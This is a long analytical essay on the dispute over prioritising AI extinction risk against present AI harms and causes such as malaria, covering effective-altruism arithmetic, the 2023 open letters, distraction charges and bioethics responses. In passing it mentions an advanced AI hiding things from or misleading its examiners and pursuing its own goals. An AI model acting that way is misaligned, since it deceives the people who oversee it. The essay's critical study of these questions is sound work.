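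Gloor's case for prioritising AI is strongest if a few AI systems quickly come to dominate the world, because whoever shapes their goals would then shape the future. If machines improve gradually across the whole economy, a small group of altruists has much less influence. Vinding doesn't dismiss the danger, but he asks people to compare it with other serious risks, including some that nobody has thought of yet, and recommends more research on what to prioritise.

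His scepticism about AI progress has held up only in part. He listed meaningful conversation and learning quickly from a few examples as things computers could not do, and chatbots now do both to a considerable extent. He also said that a long lack of progress in AI would be weak evidence against making AI safety the priority. By the same logic, rapid progress should count somewhat in favour of doing so. His point about mines and factories has held up better, because programs that write excellent software still can't refine copper.

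If superintelligence arrived in 2035, Ng would have been wrong about what deserved work in 2015, and Vinding would have to reconsider how fast machines can improve. O'Neil could still say that employers had spent twenty years rejecting people by algorithm while clever men discussed superintelligence, and Srinivasan could still doubt the calculations. AlgorithmWatch's criticism also does not depend on superintelligence being far off. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence undermine efforts to govern AI.

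### Malaria nets and a number nobody can measure

Effective altruists responded with their own claim about which problems should come first. Many of them compare problems by how much harm they do (scale), how few resources they already get (neglectedness) and how much of them extra work would solve (tractability). According to Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used this method in 2018 and ranked AI above global health.

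Neglectedness matters because the method concerns what the next dollar would achieve, rather than what the average dollar achieves. Srinivasan gives the example of doctors in a rich country. The average doctor there helps save many lives, but one more would add little because others already do most of the life-saving work. Similarly, an extra $10 million would increase a $50 million field's funding by 20%, but a $4 billion field's by only 0.25%. This difference favours the smaller field if its best opportunities still lack money. But a field can be small because nothing useful can be done in it, so the method must also consider tractability.

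Sadoff objects that AI takes priority over more tangible causes simply because it is speculative. This is overstated, since an alien invasion is also speculative and 80,000 Hours doesn't advise graduates to prepare for one. But one part of the method is much harder to apply to speculative causes.

MacAskill estimated in 2015 that $3,400 given to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a life. The charity evaluator GiveWell has more recently published estimates closer to $5,000. At $5,000 per life, a donor with $10 million can save about 2,000 lives by funding bed nets.

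If she gives the money to AI safety instead, reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 4 million would save 2,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. The required reduction seems very small. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, her donation only has to remove 1/400,000 of that risk to match the nets. Someone who considers AI safety research at all useful may think $10 million would easily do that.

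AI safety is ten times as good as nets if the gift cuts the risk by 1 in 400,000, but only a tenth as good if it cuts the risk by 1 in 40 million. No one can tell these cases apart. Researchers have tested nets by comparing deaths in villages that received them with deaths in villages that didn't, but they can't run such a trial for extinction. The gift might also increase the risk, for instance if a safety technique makes AI more useful and companies build dangerous systems sooner.

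Counting years of life saved instead of lives would make bed nets look somewhat better, because malaria mostly kills small children. This might change the result by a factor of two, which is far less than the uncertainty in the estimate for AI.

### Adding future people

Longtermists also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out. If humanity instead lasted another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years, there would be about 100 trillion future lives. The cut in extinction risk that equals saving 2,000 lives would then fall from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 50 billion.

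| What $10 million does to the chance of extinction | Lives saved on average, living people only | Lives saved on average, with a million more years |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 in 400,000 | 20,000 | 250 million |
| Cuts it by 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | 25 million |
| Cuts it by 1 in 40 million | 200 | 2.5 million |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it by 1 in 40 million | 200 lost | 2.5 million lost |

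In every row, bed nets save about 2,000 lives, not counting the descendants of the children they protect. Counting future people turns even a tiny benefit into an overwhelming case for AI safety, but it magnifies a mistake just as much. The donor still needs to know whether her money reduces the risk at all.

Bostrom's own estimate, far larger than 100 trillion, is that 10⁵² people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) could live in the future if humanity learned to travel between stars and run minds on computers. Srinivasan and O'Neil both attack a calculation based on numbers of this kind. In that calculation, even if the estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

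With the figures Srinivasan gives, that result is too small by a factor of ten billion. Multiplying 10⁵⁰ expected future people by a 1 in 10²⁰ cut in risk gives 10³⁰ lives, but the stated answer is 10²⁰. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion, which should make people uneasy, because a calculation does little to guide a decision if an error of that size doesn't affect it.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint after the conference at Google, in an article that *Against longtermism* quotes. He imagined a wizard who says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. Multiplying the tiny chance that the wizard is right by 10⁵² future lives gives a larger expected benefit than anything else you could buy for $10. Srinivasan objects that the more uncertain the figures are, the less a calculation helps and the more people fall back on common sense. She contrasts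 this with the case of an Oxford student whom MacAskill advised on whether to go into politics. He could at least look up how often politically ambitious students on the student's course had become members of parliament, which was about one in thirty.

Longtermists can reply that if AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone this century, the danger to living people is reason enough to act. This argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities or on 10⁵² possible future lives, so it answers the charge that they care only about imaginary people. It doesn't fully answer Srinivasan, because a large risk doesn't imply that a particular donation reduces it by a large or even a known amount.

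Caring about future people also doesn't necessarily lead to working on AI. The forum post *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that it usually does, with more than 75% stated confidence, but its author's main doubt is how bad biological risks could be. A longtermist who worried more about engineered pandemics than about AI might work on problems close to bioethics.

The philosopher Peter Singer raised a stranger difficulty in 2015, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces in *Friendly AI*. Bostrom's definition concerned the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth. Singer says that if conscious machines replaced us and flourished, the death of every living human would be a very small part of the loss Bostrom feared, and the rest would not happen. *The standard case for delaying AI* makes the same point against longtermists who want to slow AI down. They can reply that the machines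 might not be conscious or might create a miserable future, but then the huge number in their calculation depends on what machines feel, which is no easier to measure than the effect of the donation. Someone who only wants living people not to die avoids this problem.

### Attempts to end the quarrel

While effective altruists compared AI with malaria, several researchers tried to reconcile concern about near-term AI with concern about long-term AI. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, published *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* in 2017. He called the factions "presentists" and "futurists" and thought the division between them mattered less than the one between people who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. A computer scientist who has never thought about the effects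 of her work helps neither faction, and if one of them persuades her to start, both may gain. Baum also recommended technical research and policies that would improve AI of any kind. In practice, he advised emphasising near-term AI, since researchers and officials were more interested in it.

This is Grunwald's growing-pie argument with a more definite account of where the extra people would come from. It is less useful to a foundation that must choose between two applicants for its last grant when both already care about society.

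In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for connections between the two sets of concerns. Some research could serve both, such as work on making AI systems easier to understand. A bank could use it to find out why its software refuses loans to women, and a laboratory could use it to check whether a much more powerful system was hiding something. Early laws and institutions may also shape what governments can do later. These connections give some support to the common remedy assumed in Alexander's climate comparison, but only for particular projects. A method that explains a loan decision may fail on a system that is trying to mislead its examiners.

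In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels themselves caused much of the trouble. People use "long-term" for several things at once, and Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions:

- How advanced is the AI?
- How far into the future do its effects reach?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

Mass surveillance, for example, doesn't require superintelligence, yet it could help a dictatorship last for generations. Someone who sorts research into "near-term" and "long-term" may misclassify it or leave it out. Clearer questions can help people find such neglected subjects and unexpected allies, but they don't determine how many resources each subject should get.

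Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the most political proposal, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. One person may want outside experts to inspect AI systems because she fears racial discrimination, and another because he fears that AI will help someone build a weapon. Both can support a law requiring inspections without settling which fear is more important. But the disagreement returns when the inspectors have 100 hours and must decide how many to spend on each.

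All four papers give reasons to expect cooperation but do not measure it. They also concern only AI, so even if the factions had reconciled and written excellent laws together, nobody would have bought more malaria bed nets as a result.

### Would safe superintelligence solve the other problems?

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also defend AI safety against those outside concerns. Under the heading "Something Else Takes Priority", they collect claims that people should first deal with biased algorithms, privacy, unemployment or accidents with self-driving cars, and similar claims about war, climate change, pandemics and social injustice. The list is useful but partisan, because Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the arguments by the kind of mistake they think each one contains.

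They reply that the choice isn't either-or, and that revealing one danger makes people more aware of similar ones. They state the second claim as fact, though some psychologists later tested it. They add that climate change may be catastrophic without causing extinction, and that human-level AI may arrive before its worst effects. Their boldest reply is that safe superintelligence is a possible "meta-solution" to all other existential threats, so attention to AI risk "will dominate". This fits badly with the claim that nobody has to choose, because if AI would solve the other threats, they can wait.

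The idea that AI could solve our other problems is older than their survey. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a review of a book about superintelligence, describes a machine so powerful that it "would either solve all our problems or kill us all". The hope for solutions is reasonable, because a system that far surpassed human scientists might find vaccines, cheap clean energy and warning signs of pandemics that people would miss.

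As an argument about priorities, though, it has several weaknesses. Many of the problems on the list don't require a new invention. Nets, drains and the drugs that Farmer's patients couldn't get already exist. Poor people go without them because nobody pays for them, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly might not change that. Vinding's point about mines and factories also applies, since someone would still have to build the drains.

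Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If superintelligence ended the disease in 15 years and annual deaths stayed the same until then, 9 million people would die first. People who want to slow AI down to make it safe may be right, but doing so would lengthen the wait, so they can't also use the eventual cure as a reason to neglect bed nets in the meantime.

The meta-solution also makes little difference to the donor with $10 million. Suppose safe superintelligence would save a billion people from dying early of poverty and disease. Even if we generously add them to the 8 billion it would spare from extinction, the stakes rise only to 9 billion lives, and the cut in risk needed to save as many lives as the nets falls from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 4.5 million. Her decision still depends on how much safer her money would make AI, which nobody knows.

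## The public dispute of 2023 over extinction and present harms

Until 2023, the debate over whether AI deserved so much concern was mostly among philosophers, programmers and donors. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought in newspapers and governments and narrowed the argument. Critics now mostly compared the risks of AI that might exist one day with the harms of AI that employers, police forces and advertisers were already using. Few still compared AI with other priorities such as malaria.

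### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from late March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed early, and more than 31,000 people eventually joined them. The most alarming passages were about machines that might replace us and the loss of control over civilisation. Others were about propaganda and jobs, and the recommendations included new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause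 would not affect systems already on the market.

The first source the letter listed was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, accused the letter's backers of "fearmongering and AI hype" in a reply published on 31 March by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They liked some of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media were reproducing old forms of oppression, and a handful of people were gaining power over everyone else.

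The critics' claim that the letter addresses "none" of the present harms is too strong. The letter mentions propaganda, which is a harm of synthetic media, and opposes leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the four critics quote with approval. They are right that it never mentions the workers or the data. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted to give a say to migrants, artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing output.

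Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, also said the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock also signed, and they are unlikely to have meant it as a reason to neglect climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the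 world had to address the harm AI was already doing.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Otherwise, the paper argued, it was hard to see why the threat was as pressing as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change (which the statement left out).

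This leaves out people who think dangerous systems are ten years away and that preparing for them will take ten years. An executive may also believe that rivals would carry on without him, so closing his own data centres would achieve nothing. That could be true, although it is also very convenient for him to believe.

In late June, Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which helps technology companies and could bring more dangerous weapons. They also argued that this fear lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, at the expense of everyone else who knows or cares about AI.

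In early November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AIPressRoom's *People shouldn’t pay such a high price for calling out AI harms*, from the same week, describes Silicon Valley's story about existential risk as increasingly dominant and criticises it for taking attention from present harm. The summit did emphasise the most advanced systems, but the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed there mentions bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm.

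### The critics' reasons

Gebru and her three co-authors had an objection to talk of "powerful digital minds" that has little to do with scarce attention. They thought such language deceives people into believing that there is somebody behind the text. Users then trust the output too much and blame the machine when it does damage. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, for instance, people may ask what the chatbot wanted when they should ask why a company released it.

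Gebru was more direct about motives in June at RightsCon, a large digital rights conference in Costa Rica. *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023) covered the conference for MIT Technology Review. According to Swoboda and colleagues' account of that article, Gebru called the existential threat a diversion created by people who were pouring money into AI companies. She doubted the credibility of anyone who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. That seems harsh on people who switched because the systems improved faster than they expected, as Hinton said he did.

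Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch spoke at the same conference and wanted people to concentrate on AI's known problems. She listed misinformation, biased data and results, and the loss of privacy. Her reason resembles Nordmann's preference for credible futures. It is a good reason to start with known problems if the unknown ones can wait, but showing that they can wait requires a separate argument.

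Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to Margaret Mitchell, told El País in April 2024 that the extinction claim was "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the rule against killing people. She said that concentrating on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

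Mitchell's argument depends mostly on her claim that extinction is unlikely, which she makes before she turns to distraction. If she is right, attention to extinction is largely wasted, even if it takes none away from present harms. If she is wrong, some loss of attention to other subjects may be worth accepting. Noema's essay similarly presents extinction by rogue AI as extremely unlikely, and suggests that researchers can reduce what risk there is by working on tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority.

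The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes a blog about effective altruism, opened a series on the harms of trying to prevent existential risks with the distraction argument. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued in his March 2024 post that companies talk about extinction to look safety-minded while avoiding pressure over the damage they already do. He thought politicians use the same talk to hide their failure to deal with that damage.

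### Scarce attention and corporate interest

Critics who make these complaints often combine two charges. The first is the familiar claim that attention is scarce, which can be true even if no one has a bad motive. The second is that AI companies benefit from talk about the future because they would rather discuss imaginary systems than the ones they are selling.

The charge about scarcity is a claim of displacement, so testing it requires counts of articles, hearings or grants and an estimate of what those counts would otherwise have been. A parliamentary diary would be even better evidence because it could show displacement directly, for example if a committee had cancelled a session on facial recognition to make room for one on superintelligence.

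The charge about companies could be true even if present harms got more attention than before. Suppose newspapers published twice as many articles about biased algorithms, but ministers were so impressed by executives' warnings that they let the executives write a voluntary code instead of passing a law. Counting articles would not reveal this. Testing the charge would require lobbying records, successive drafts of legislation, and evidence of what companies asked for in private while issuing public warnings.

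This charge also has weaker and stronger versions. Undark's version concerns incentives, because warning about a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harm. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* goes further and treats warnings from the industry as "glorified press releases". An even stronger version would be that executives planned the diversion. But even proof of a plan would not settle whether AI is dangerous, just as the fact that smoke alarm companies profit from fear of fire does not show that fire is harmless.

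Unlike a smoke-alarm company, which doesn't start the fires it warns about, an AI company that warns of extinction is warning about its own product. It's unclear whether this is good for business. The warning may convince investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, but it may also convince regulators that the product needs a licence or shouldn't exist.

The behaviour of other companies also complicates the charge. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement of May 2023. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, dismissed the more futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at Bletchley. Executives were therefore making the distraction argument too. It would be odd to suspect Sam Altman of OpenAI of self-interest when he warns about extinction but not Clegg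 when he plays it down. Meta was giving away its models for others to adapt, and strict rules for powerful systems would have made that harder. Perhaps each company preferred to discuss the risk that was least awkward for it. That suspicion is reasonable, but it gives no particular reason to think that talk of extinction serves the industry as a whole. Bioethicists took up conflicts of interest again in 2024.

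### Four alleged effects

In a paper released in January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn these complaints into a testable argument. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four alleged effects, on investment, executives' influence, corporate messages and legislation. Their second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

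They say they are reconstructing a line of thought, not any one critic's view. Their version requires more than a critic needs, since one of the four effects might be enough. It also leaves out the simplest version of the scarcity charge, in which an editor has room for one AI story and prints the one about extinction. All four effects work through companies or politicians, so this simpler charge comes up only when they discuss the second premise.

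Swoboda and colleagues point to ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the investment boom. They also deny that every warning makes the technology look impressive. Some research on existential risk concerns people who might use AI to make biological weapons, and that doesn't require an all-powerful machine. This is a fair correction to Nature, but they cite nobody who looked for an effect on investment and found none. Someone could have asked investors, or compared companies whose founders warned about extinction with similar companies whose founders didn't.

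Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the statement of May 2023, as well as executives. They think executives are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, like the tobacco and energy executives who dominated earlier debates, usually by playing risks down. But the list of signatures doesn't show who got to meet the prime minister. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, and attribute this to ordinary profit-seeking. Critics could agree and reply that the risk of extinction gives executives a more respectable excuse for seeking profit.

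The paper's evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future is its weakest. One example is from February 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. He was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company can apologise for bad pictures and still lobby about superintelligence. The other example is a July 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI wanted less discussion of risk inside the company, but that is little evidence of which risks its executives preferred to discuss in public. A researcher could have measured how much of each large company's submissions to one government inquiry concerned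 existing products.

They make a good argument about incentives. A company that frightens politicians with talk of extinction risks more regulation of everything it does, including its current products. Whether that risk is too great depends on how well the company can shape the resulting rules, so lobbying records are again the relevant evidence.

Swoboda and colleagues use two American examples to answer the claim that politicians had stopped caring about present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. He also vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller systems that might do as much damage. These examples refute the claim, but they don't show that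 concern about catastrophic risk took no time from other work, because the legislature had spent months on the bill he vetoed. The veto was also a poor guide to later policy, since Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk from frontier models a year later.

They admit that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk but find this unsurprising, because international meetings deal with global problems, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on air pollution. But several of the harms Gebru and her co-authors listed, such as synthetic media, also cross borders, and a company in California can hire people in Kenya to filter its chatbot's worst output.

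### "Some distraction"

Swoboda and colleagues then turn to the second premise and argue that the four effects, even if real, needn't take attention or resources away from present harms. Their sources include a blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest and funding for AI ethics had held steady or grown. But they concede that the effects could "in principle and in practice lead to *some* distraction".

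Their example is data governance. A regulator worried about present harm might tell companies to remove racist and abusive material from their training data. On some accounts of existential risk, this would do nothing to stop a much more capable system from pursuing its own goals. A regulator with 20 engineers would have to choose between this work and work on existential risk if each needed 15.

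The concession that there may be "some distraction" matters more than the paper's summary suggests, because many of the critics meant something close to that, and few said that attention to present harms would disappear. The remaining dispute is about how much attention moved, which neither Swoboda and colleagues nor the critics they answer estimate. Swoboda and colleagues do establish that the critics had asserted far more than they had shown, and it's reasonable to put the burden of proof on people who make a causal claim.

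Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper discloses this affiliation, along with one at the university KU Leuven. The affiliation is a reason to look carefully at how the team chose its examples, but not to reject the arguments, especially in a dispute where people so often discuss motives instead of evidence. The examples are few, and nearly all support the same conclusion. A handful of American episodes and a blog post are enough to refute a sweeping claim about distraction, but not to support the broad reassurance that political leaders and companies continue to focus on present-day issues.

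### The reply to Nature

Huw Price and Matthew Connelly had a different objection to the Nature editorial. Both had led research on existential risk at Cambridge, where Connelly then directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) pointed out that people can worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar case in TIME that August, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Price and Connelly added that present and future dangers are connected. If addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, for example, society will be worse at dealing with every other threat.

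Their main argument, like Roache's against studying only likely events, is that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is improbable. Hospitals apply this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary blood test. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

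Price and Connelly's example of managers forgetting this is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned the day before that it was too cold to launch. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while the engineers Richard Feynman later surveyed estimated the chance at about 1 in 100.

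They suggest a safety standard based on commercial aviation for AI that might kill everyone. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight, which they offer as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. They think Nature's editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to show that the risk from AI was that small, and that dismissing it as fearmongering was therefore irresponsible.

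In this comparison, one in 10 million is the risk of a single flight, which the world accepts more than 36 million times a year. It isn't clear whether the equivalent for AI would be a new model, a year of development or the whole history of the technology, and these would give very different limits. The choice makes little difference, though, because even a single 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, and many AI researchers think the chance is thousands of times larger.

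So Price and Connelly have a strong case that the risk deserves study, but they haven't shown how much, or who should give up resources for it. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also clear a bar that low, and the rule gives no way to divide a budget among them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, his revision of October 2023, Price admits that time and money are finite. He expects his coordinated approach to reduce inefficient specialisation, but he doesn't say which projects a funder following it should drop.

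They also don't consider the harm a false alarm can do. In the hospital, a false alarm leads to a blood test. Nature's editors thought that alarm about AI led to more investment in the technology, weaker regulation and a faster arms race, effects that would fall on people whom existing systems harm. If the editors were right, warnings might even raise the risk of catastrophe. Price objects that the editorial attacks scientists' motives, and he and Connelly want decision makers to ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Gebru would presumably say that an attack on an adviser's motives does affect credibility when the adviser owns shares.

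In October, Nature published a short letter in which both men argued that AI governance must also deal with long-term risks. By then Price had come to see the quarrel itself as "a wholly unnecessary distraction from some of the most important issues of our time".

### A contest over status

Some people who fear extinction doubt that the distraction complaint is really about attention. They point out that hardly anyone says talk about incompetent police distracts from corrupt police. The same reformers usually complain about both, and a newspaper reader angered by one story may want to read the other. By contrast, it sounds natural to say that a war on drug cartels distracts from treating addicts, because supporters of the two policies disagree about almost everything else.

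On this view, "X distracts from Y" often means that the people who care about X are rivals of the people who care about Y. If a government acts to prevent extinction, it implies that the people who spent years warning about it were right. Journalists then call them more often, and their opinions on other subjects carry more weight. Researchers who called the danger a fantasy lose standing, and so do the causes they speak for. Few would reason like this consciously, but the rivalry would explain why groups that both want to restrain AI companies argue so bitterly. DAIR's reply fits this pattern fairly well, since Gebru and her co-authors call longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and refuse to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals".

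A simpler explanation, however, is that some critics thought extinction very unlikely. If reporters kept asking a police reformer about officers possessed by demons, she would call demons a distraction from corruption because she didn't believe in them, even if she felt no jealousy of exorcists. The warnings of 2023 sounded rather like that to someone who thinks extinction as unlikely as Melanie Mitchell does. The status explanation can also be applied to people who fear extinction, since they gain standing if their critics look petty.

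Even if rivalry is behind the dispute, the critics may still be right about displacement. A summit has a fixed number of seats, and a minister has a short list of people to call. When one group gains standing, its members may get seats that others would have had. In that way, status could lead one kind of AI concern to displace another. Guest lists could provide some evidence, particularly for meetings held both before and after May 2023, but nobody who offers the status explanation has gone through them. Gebru and her co-authors may have been fighting over status, but not only for themselves, since they also wanted gig workers and migrants in the room.

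### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Of the four critics, Thorstad has restated the argument most clearly. In 2025 he discussed existential risk on the bioethics podcast Bio(un)ethical, in the episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. That October he told the podcast Into AI Safety that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and possibly billions, from saving lives at about $5,000 each to paying high salaries for work on AI safety. This repeats the older comparison with global health. The upper figure looks too high, since his interviewer, Jacob Haimes, estimated that all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 came to about $180 million, and some of that may not have been diverted from global health.

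Thorstad also described a form of displacement that Swoboda and colleagues don't consider. He thinks people worried about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety", which ought to include dangers such as military AI and the theft of information by foreign governments. A foundation that sets aside money for AI safety may then believe it has dealt with the subject, while researchers on those other dangers find it harder to get funding. This would be fairly easy to check by reading funders' calls for safety proposals and the proposals they reject.

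Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Kaltheuner don't appear to have withdrawn the argument, but this is weak evidence that they still hold it, since people rarely announce that they have stopped making a point.

Kayser-Bril (2026) repeats the charge about companies in an AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, but reverses one of Swoboda and colleagues' examples. He agrees that tobacco companies played down the danger of their product, notes that even the nuclear industry did so, and argues that AI executives' behaviour therefore needs explaining. He suggests that they found a new strategy of exaggerating future danger so that current problems would look small and only the makers of AI would seem able to control it. As a precedent he cites Musk, who he believes promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block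 a high-speed railway in California.

Kayser-Bril's evidence comes mainly from Europe, which Swoboda and colleagues largely ignore. The European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

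The speech is good evidence that the warning reached the top of European politics, but it does little to show that the warning was a corporate trick. Kayser-Bril attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it and more than a hundred professors also signed. He admits he is guessing about motive, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in a secret meeting. The timing also gives his argument little support. If he means the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act, it came more than two years after the speech, and by then European governments had other reasons to loosen the rules, such as fear of falling behind American companies.

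The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It regulates present uses of AI, such as hiring software, and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. If talk of extinction weakened the protection against present harms, some protections in the Commission's 2021 draft should be missing from the final text, and the companies' submissions should show whether they asked for their removal.

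## Bioethicists argue over AI existential risk, 2024–2025

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and four colleagues submitted *AI and the falling sky* on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The Journal of Medical Ethics published it online on 4 April 2024 and printed it that December, along with commentaries and a reply. With this exchange, the quarrel of 2023 spread to bioethics, a field that has long dealt with experts who have financial interests and with decisions about whom to treat first.

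The title alludes to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare, which concludes that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. A lion calms the animals before they run into the sea. Jecker and colleagues see something similar in the "calamity thinking" of technology leaders. The comparison is harsher than their conclusion, because the hare was simply wrong, while they recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other ethical concerns.

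### Conflicts of interest

They take their working definition of existential risk from Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who treated it as the worst kind of global catastrophic risk. Such risks may come from nature (an asteroid), unintended consequences (a pandemic) or hostile acts (a nuclear attack). This breadth helps their argument because it puts climate change and drug-resistant infections in the same category as AI. If the term meant only extinction, some of their examples would be hard to include.

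They then note that many of the best-known people raising the alarm build AI or fund it. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one. An executive may sincerely want humanity to survive and also own shares that rise when people think AI is powerful. Friendships, politics and lawsuits can also bias people's judgement, and they may not notice it. Most of the powerful AI companies are in rich Western countries, so their staff may mistake local worries for universal ones.

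This is a better argument than the 2023 accusations that executives were staging a diversion, because it doesn't require anybody to lie. It also supports a milder conclusion. The conflict of interest is a good reason to keep executives from running the debate, but it gives little reason to think that the danger is small. When a drug company pays a doctor who recommends its drug, a sensible patient asks a doctor the company doesn't pay. In the AI debate, some people without shares in an AI company agree with the executives about extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

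The paper's figures on industry influence are weaker than they look. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics and say that most came from the technology industry. In the review, private companies issued 19 of the 84, which is less than a quarter, though more than any other type of organisation. Jecker and colleagues also say that industry-affiliated authors produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics "year over year" between 2014 and 2022. The 71% appears to be the yearly growth in industry's output, and academics could still have published far more than industry despite that growth.

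Neither figure concerns extinction. Transparency, fairness and privacy were among the most common principles in those 84 documents. Company ethicists who write about fair algorithms may do it badly or in the company's interest, but they are adding to the discussion of present harms. A 2022 study led by Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, one of the paper's authors, is more relevant. It found that industry and others with a stake in AI had a larger role in ethics guidance than the public did.

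### Who speaks for humanity?

Longtermists often claim to speak for everyone. William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and then say what they would want people to do now. Toby Ord argues that people alive today are a tiny minority of all who may ever live.

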